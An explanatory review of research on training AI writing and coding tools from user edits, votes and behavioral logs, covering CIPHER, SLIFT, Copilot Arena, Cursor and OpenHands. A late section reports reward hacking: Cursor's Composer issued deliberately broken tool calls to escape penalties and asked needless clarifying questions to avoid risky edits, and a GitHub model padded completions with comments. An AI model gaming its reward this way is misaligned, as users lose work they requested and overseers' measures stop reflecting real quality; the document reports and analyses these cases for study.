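Gao and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. The simulated user wanted a different style for each kind of document, and nothing told the assistant which kind it had. The table shows the total number of tokens changed over 200 requests, averaged over three runs:

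| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| True preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by about 37% as much as using the true preference did on summaries, and 72% as much on emails. Its task was probably easier in the simulation than it would be with people, because the simulated user's tastes were short lists of phrases, the same form CIPHER uses to describe them, and the same model both wrote the descriptions and acted on the original lists.

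The human checks were small. In one, seven people voted on which of two summaries was better, and the majority decided each pair. CIPHER beat the method that puts past edits in the prompt on 11 of 15 pairs. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. Against summaries written with the true preference, the paper reports a 23.7% win rate for CIPHER, which is impossible with 15 pairs because three wins would be 20% and four would be 26.7%. With either count, the votes put the three methods in the same order as the simulated edits did. This is a small decision test, with far too few pairs to rely on.

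In the other check, three people edited a mixture of 20 summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But Gao and colleagues had told them which preference to apply, so the result measures how well the summaries followed a description, not whether CIPHER could learn what those three people wanted.

Later work with real people has found difficulties that a simulated user didn't have. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, people edited AI drafts towards their own style, but the results were still much closer to AI writing than to what they wrote unaided. From those edits, CIPHER would have learned only the part of their style that they restored. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) mentions an earlier criticism of PRELUDE, that people only edit summaries and never write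 their own, and replies that asking users to write from scratch would make the tool worse to use. A few samples of a user's existing writing could help without creating extra work.

Training on experts' edits also requires care. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on clinical notes, criticises PRELUDE for using fully simulated edits that are not informed by how people really edit. Based on its own findings, it also warns against treating every clinician's edit as the correct answer. A clinician may fix an error, but may also change wording that a colleague would have kept.

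*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) offers a way to separate these cases, though it applies the method to users' follow-up messages and does not treat direct edits as a separate kind of feedback. The method, SLIFT, splits the user's next message into parts and sorts each by its relation to the original request. Suppose the tenant asked for an email about a boiler, got one about a radiator, and replied, "It's the boiler. And ask for an answer by Friday." The first part is a "Fix", because any valid email had to mention the boiler. The second is a "Spec", because the original request allowed emails with or without a deadline. Anything unrelated or unclear is "Null", and the model learns nothing from it.

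A Fix changes the model's default behavior. For a Spec, Li and colleagues train a second component that uses the request and the draft to determine whether a similar refinement is needed, so that one tenant's deadline doesn't appear in other users' emails. The same rule could sort the changes in an edit into Fixes and Specs, since it depends on the request and not on how the user expressed the feedback. But it would be harder to apply, because the reason for a change is rarely clear from the edit, and one rewritten sentence can contain both kinds.

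### A matched comparison

None of these projects had the same people edit and vote on responses to the same requests, trained one model on the edits and another on the votes, and compared the results. Misra and colleagues leave a human study of their methods to future work.

Researchers could make a first attempt with the existing HelpSteer3 data by training one reward model on the edit pairs and another on votes for the same requests, then testing each model on held-out edits and votes. But the editors and voters had different jobs, and the editors were making changes that other people wanted. A proper experiment needs people who want the text for their own use.

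Suppose 200 office workers use an assistant for their own email. For each request, the software randomly shows either one draft, which the worker edits and sends, or two drafts, in which case the worker first votes for one. All drafts come from the same model. The worker will probably edit the winning draft before sending it. The researchers should leave these edits out of the training data for the votes-only model, but they could train another model on both the votes and these edits, as Meta did for Llama 3.

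Edits and votes can be compared at equal working time or at equal extra time, which counts only the time added to collect the data. If an edit takes three minutes and a vote takes one, 100 hours of work gives 2,000 edits or 6,000 votes. But the edits take almost no extra time, because the workers needed the emails anyway. The researchers should report both comparisons, because edits could do worse than votes when working time is equal but better when only the extra time counts.

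Researchers also need to separate the new text an edit provides from the editor's judgment that it is better. Another group of workers could vote between drafts and their edited versions without knowing which is which. Researchers could then train one model on these votes and another on the edits, using the same texts and changing only the labels. If the two models performed equally well, the edits' value would lie mainly in the new text.

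In the final test, the workers would use both trained models on new requests. For some requests, they would edit a draft from one model, chosen at random. For others, they would vote between the two models' drafts without knowing which model wrote which. Each model will probably do better on the measure it was trained for, so the edit-trained model would also have to do well in the votes. If its drafts needed less editing but lost the votes, it might only have learned to write emails that people don't bother to change.

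A small experiment can miss a large difference between the edit-trained and vote-trained models, so failing to find one would not be enough to show that edits can replace votes. The researchers should decide in advance how much worse the edit-trained model may be. If they would accept a true win rate as low as 45%, and the two models are in fact equally good, about 800 independent votes would give them an 80% chance of ruling out anything lower. They would need more votes if each worker votes many times, because one person's votes tend to be similar.

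## What the logs of deployed tools show

Companies that sell AI tools already choose between models partly by what users do with the output. Their logs are therefore relevant to the decision test of whether behavior and votes would lead a company to pick the same system. Programming tools are the best place to look because the code editor records whether a developer accepted a suggestion, and version-control software records whether the code was still there when the project changed.

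### Votes inside the code editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from developers during their ordinary work. Its free extension for the editor Visual Studio Code shows two completions of the code at the cursor, each from a different model, one above the other in random order. The extension waits until both completions are ready before showing either. Pressing Tab inserts the top one, and Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one. The extension counts the inserted completion as the winner. A developer who wants neither keeps typing, which leaves no vote.

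This choice is somewhere between a vote and an edit. It has consequences because the chosen completion goes into the developer's own file, but the developer only picks between two displayed texts. Chi and colleagues did not track what happened to the code afterwards, but suggest doing so in future.

Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models to 1,642 users, who cast 11,604 votes, a rate of about 0.26%. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reports that GitHub Copilot users accepted 27% of the completions they saw in early 2022. The two rates may not be directly comparable, since some of the 4.5 million suggestions may never have been displayed. Even so, the votes come from the unusual cases where at least one completion looked worth inserting.

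The longer a pair took to appear, the less likely developers were to choose either completion. Chi and colleagues therefore made the extension pick fast pairs more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Because the two completions appear together, a slow model also delays its faster opponent, so the ranking hardly penalises the slow model. In an ordinary product, developers would accept fewer of the slow model's completions because of the delay. A company that chose a model by these votes alone could ship one that developers find too slow, even though they prefer its completions.

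Developers chose the top completion 86% of the time, even though the two completions were shown in random order. Chi and colleagues point out that developers took a median of six seconds to choose, which is too long for a reflex. But six seconds is also enough time to read the top completion, find it acceptable and never look at the other. Suppose developers always choose the top completion when they don't compare the two, and choose it half the time when they do. To reach 86%, they must have skipped the comparison in 72% of all votes.

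Those votes don't favor any model, because each model appears on top about equally often, but they pull every win rate towards 50%. The scores in the ranking imply that the best model beat the worst in only about 55% of votes. If 72% of votes involved no comparison, the best model beat the worst in about 70% of the rest. Many of the votes may therefore be closer to accepting a single suggestion than to choosing between two.

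### Comparison with votes in chat

Chi and colleagues compared their ranking, which comes from developers' choices, with LM Arena's, which comes from votes on chat answers. The rank correlation was 0.62 with LM Arena's votes on coding and 0.48 with its votes on all subjects. It was only between −0.15 and 0.10 with three automatic benchmarks that mark code as pass or fail.

These correlations are very uncertain because each is based on at most ten models. A 95% confidence interval for the 0.62 correlation runs from roughly 0 to 0.9. Five of the ten models also had nearly equal scores in Copilot Arena, so their order is mostly chance, which alone would lower the correlation.

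The tasks also differed. Every Copilot Arena request contained existing code, and most required the model to fill a gap in it. Only 40% of LM Arena's coding requests included any code, and 2.6% involved filling a gap. The type of task affects the ranking. When Chi and colleagues compared work on websites and servers with algorithm problems, the win rate shifted by more than 16 percentage points for 14 of the 45 pairs of models. When they compared Python with other programming languages, it shifted that much for only three pairs. Some of the 14 shifts are probably due to chance, because algorithm problems supplied at most about 46 votes per pair on average.

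The users also differed, since LM Arena is open to anyone curious about AI, while Copilot Arena attracts people who install an extension to write code. The 0.62 therefore reflects differences in the tasks, the people and whether the choice had real consequences, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) examines what people valued in about 500 choices from each of three settings: code completions from Copilot Arena, chat answers about code from LM Arena, and instructed editing. In instructed editing, a developer highlights some code, says what to change and picks between two models' versions. People vote in all three settings, and the models do the editing, so the study does not compare people's edits with their votes.

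What makes a good answer seems to depend on the setting. Mittal and colleagues estimated how much various qualities influenced developers and language models acting as judges. In completion and editing, developers gave more weight than the judges did to clear, explicit code. In chat, they gave more weight to details specific to their problem and less to long explanations. A company that used votes on chat answers to choose a model for its code editor could therefore choose badly, even though the data from both settings are votes.

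Mittal and colleagues also checked whether outsiders would make the same choices. The majority of their annotators agreed with the developer on 25 of 30 completions, 20 of 30 edits and 21 of 30 chat answers. These samples are too small to rank the settings, but they give a sense of how much one person's choice in context can differ from other people's votes. For completions, the researchers used only cases where the developer picked the bottom option, since a developer who picked the top one might not have read the alternative. At Copilot Arena's rates, that rule discards about six votes in seven.

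### Choosing systems by what users do

Companies usually compare deployed systems with an A/B test. They randomly assign each user or conversation to system A or system B, then compare average behavior in the two groups. Unlike in an A/B vote, nobody has to see both systems' answers to the same request, and nobody says which is better.

Random assignment is essential because people's habits differ so much. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* analyses 66,239 log entries from 113 developers on one company's industrial partner projects.

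According to this 2026 paper, developers' habits and their projects' preferences were the most significant factors in whether they accepted a suggestion. Unless users are randomly assigned to models, a model could look good simply because its users accept almost everything.

An A/B test also needs a lot of data. Suppose users keep 80% of system A's edits and 82% of system B's. The company would need about 6,000 edits from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each user contributes many. A popular coding tool can easily collect that many, but a small one would find it hard.

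The winner can depend on which behavior the company counts. GitHub originally trained Copilot to achieve the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favor a large number of short, simple suggestions. A closing bracket, for example, is easy to accept but saves almost no work. GitHub therefore added another target, accepted-and-retained characters, which measures how much suggested text stays in the code. An invented example shows how the two measures can disagree:

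| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 100 |
| Average length | 10 characters | 60 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 40 | 25 |
| Share of accepted text retained | 100% | 67% |
| Characters retained | 400 | 1,000 |

A company that counts acceptances would ship A, and one that counts retained characters would ship B. Neither company could tell from its count which system would win a vote.

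GitHub reports that its new model increased the number of characters users accepted and kept by 20%, raised the acceptance rate by 12%, and cut latency by 35%. Copilot Arena users chose faster completions more often, so some of the increase in acceptance and retention may come from speed rather than better code.

Length may also affect acceptances and votes differently. Copilot Arena's developers tended to choose the longer of two completions, whereas GitHub worried that its acceptance target favored short ones. A short suggestion is safer for someone deciding whether to accept it, because they have to check all of it, but someone who has already decided to insert one of two completions may as well take the one that does more.

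GitHub's earlier research suggests that retention is a weaker sign of a completion's value than acceptance. Ziegler and colleagues matched Copilot logs to 2,047 survey responses about productivity. Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with reported productivity, at 0.24. Every measure of retention had a lower correlation, whether it counted only completions that were still unchanged after 30 seconds to 10 minutes or allowed small edits. *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, the journal version of the study, suggests that developers value completions mainly as a starting point for further work. If so, a heavily edited completion may still have helped a great deal, and edit distance would exaggerate its faults.

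The two findings are compatible, however. Ziegler and colleagues compared different users of one system, and people who like Copilot may both accept more suggestions and report higher productivity. A correlation of 0.24 also accounts for only about 6% of the variation in reported productivity. GitHub's later concern was about training a model to raise the acceptance rate. This changes the suggestions, so the rate can stop reflecting satisfaction even if it did so reasonably well before.

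### When saying nothing earns a better score

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains directly on acceptances. Its Tab model predicts a developer's next change and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

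$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so developers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. The 28% figure alone could give the impression that the model had become much better at writing code.

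In 2026, Cursor used a similar approach for Composer, a model that can carry out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which the company releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, retrains the model and tests it before the next release. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the model learns from reactions to its own recent output rather than from outdated preferences, which were a problem for Amazon's translation models.

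In an A/B test, this training increased the share of Composer's edits that persisted in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Dissatisfied messages are stated opinions, so it is encouraging that they fell as persistence rose. But they may also have been part of the reward, in which case they aren't an independent check.

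Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the instructions it issues to read files or run commands. Cursor initially threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to issue a broken one when it was likely to fail at a task, and the failure didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as bad results.

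The other way was harder to spot. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. These questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward favored asking them whenever an edit might go wrong. Cursor noticed that the model was editing much less often and changed the reward.

Such behavior can improve the measure that a company uses to judge the model. Suppose users make 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, and keep 90% of the edits for the easy requests and 40% for the hard ones. They keep 80 edits out of 100. If the model learns to answer every hard request with a question, they keep 72 out of 80. Persistence rises from 80% to 90%, but users get eight fewer edits that they wanted. The Tab reward also encourages the model to do nothing when success is unlikely. That was the aim for Tab,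 because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but Composer's users had made a request.

GitHub had the opposite problem. An early version of its model learned to write longer completions by adding too many comments, so GitHub began penalising unnecessary comments.

Votes might have exposed some of these tricks, since a user who saw an edit beside a needless question would often choose the edit. But votes have their own weaknesses. OpenAI's labelers, for example, preferred longer summaries. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test because they are trying to get something done. Cursor, though, found the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, which it measured separately from the reward. Cursor also doesn't rely on behavior alone. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes combining online evaluation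 with a fixed set of tasks from the company's own engineers.

### Ratings and behavior from the same tool

A stricter decision test needs both explicit judgments and behavior from users of the same systems. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to providing both. It covers more than 36,000 sessions in which 15,000 users worked with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each time the agent stopped, the software invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated only 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total.

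Ratings of individual sessions correlated only weakly with what happened to the code. The correlation was 0.117 with pushing code to a shared repository and 0.101 with committing it (saving a version in the project's history), so each action accounts for less than 2% of the variation in ratings. Some weakness is expected, because the average rating was 4.07, which left little room for good sessions to stand out. People can also be satisfied with an explanation that produces no code to push.

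Ratings and code pushes agreed only weakly in single sessions, but the same model did better on both overall. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned conversations to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5, two leading models of 2025. With GPT-5, ratings were 7.83% lower and there were 16% fewer code pushes.

This is only one comparison, and the two results aren't fully independent. To make the ratings more precise, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ones, and code pushes were among its most important inputs. But they used the real ratings to correct for systematic errors in the predictions. Pushes and star ratings are also related to edits and votes but not the same, since a user may push code after rewriting half of it.

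The number of messages in the same logs was harder to interpret. Users sent 32% fewer messages with GPT-5, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these users often gave up early. But in 20 low-rated sessions that the researchers inspected, frustrated users sent many messages as they tried to recover from errors. Few messages can mean that a user gave up or that the task went smoothly, and many can mean that the user was interested or in trouble. A company that trained its agent to increase or reduce the number of messages would therefore sometimes reward it for failing.

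Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a measure much closer to an edit in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*. They divided OpenHands conversations into segments, each running from a user's request until the agent finished. For each segment, they calculated code survival, which is the share of lines the agent added or changed that remained when the project accepted the work. If the agent writes 50 lines and 40 remain, survival is 0.8.

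Even in a large log of 151,837 segments, only 4% had a survival score, because the researchers had to trace code from a segment to the final version. A simpler label, whether the project accepted the proposed change, was available for 6%. That label is cruder, since one proposal can combine several conversations, and users can undo the agent's work or add their own fixes before the project accepts the proposal.

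Survival is also a noisy measure. When a user asked the agent to remove or revert something, the chance of success by this measure was only 13 percentage points lower. Such a request may concern only a few lines, or work from an earlier segment, so it doesn't necessarily mean the latest code was bad.

Surviving code may nevertheless make good training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full. The model then solved 252 of 500 problems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 233 before training. Training on the same number of random segments gave 231. The gain is small enough that chance could explain part of it. The benchmark also checks only whether code passes tests, so the result doesn't show that developers would vote for the model's code.

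### Why code stays, and what users never saw

Surviving code, like an empty edit, is ambiguous because a log can show that a developer kept the code but not why. The code may be excellent, or the developer may have been in a hurry, missed a bug or planned to rewrite the file later. Measuring survival later doesn't resolve this ambiguity. After a month, the developer may have found a bug, but may also have deleted good code because the project no longer needed it.

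Logs also can't show whether users would have preferred an option they never saw. Suppose two systems write code that works equally well, and developers keep 90% of the edits from each. System B's code is easier to read, and 70% of developers would prefer it if they saw the two side by side. An A/B test that compared how many edits developers keep would find no difference, because few people rewrite working code just to make it clearer. The company might then pick system A because it is cheaper, without learning that most of its users would prefer system B.

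A tool could collect some of the missing evidence by occasionally showing a second completion, as Copilot Arena does, and recording how the developer edits the one they insert. The company would then have a choice and an edit from the same person on the same task. It could also ask a random sample of developers why they kept a piece of code, preferably while they still remember.
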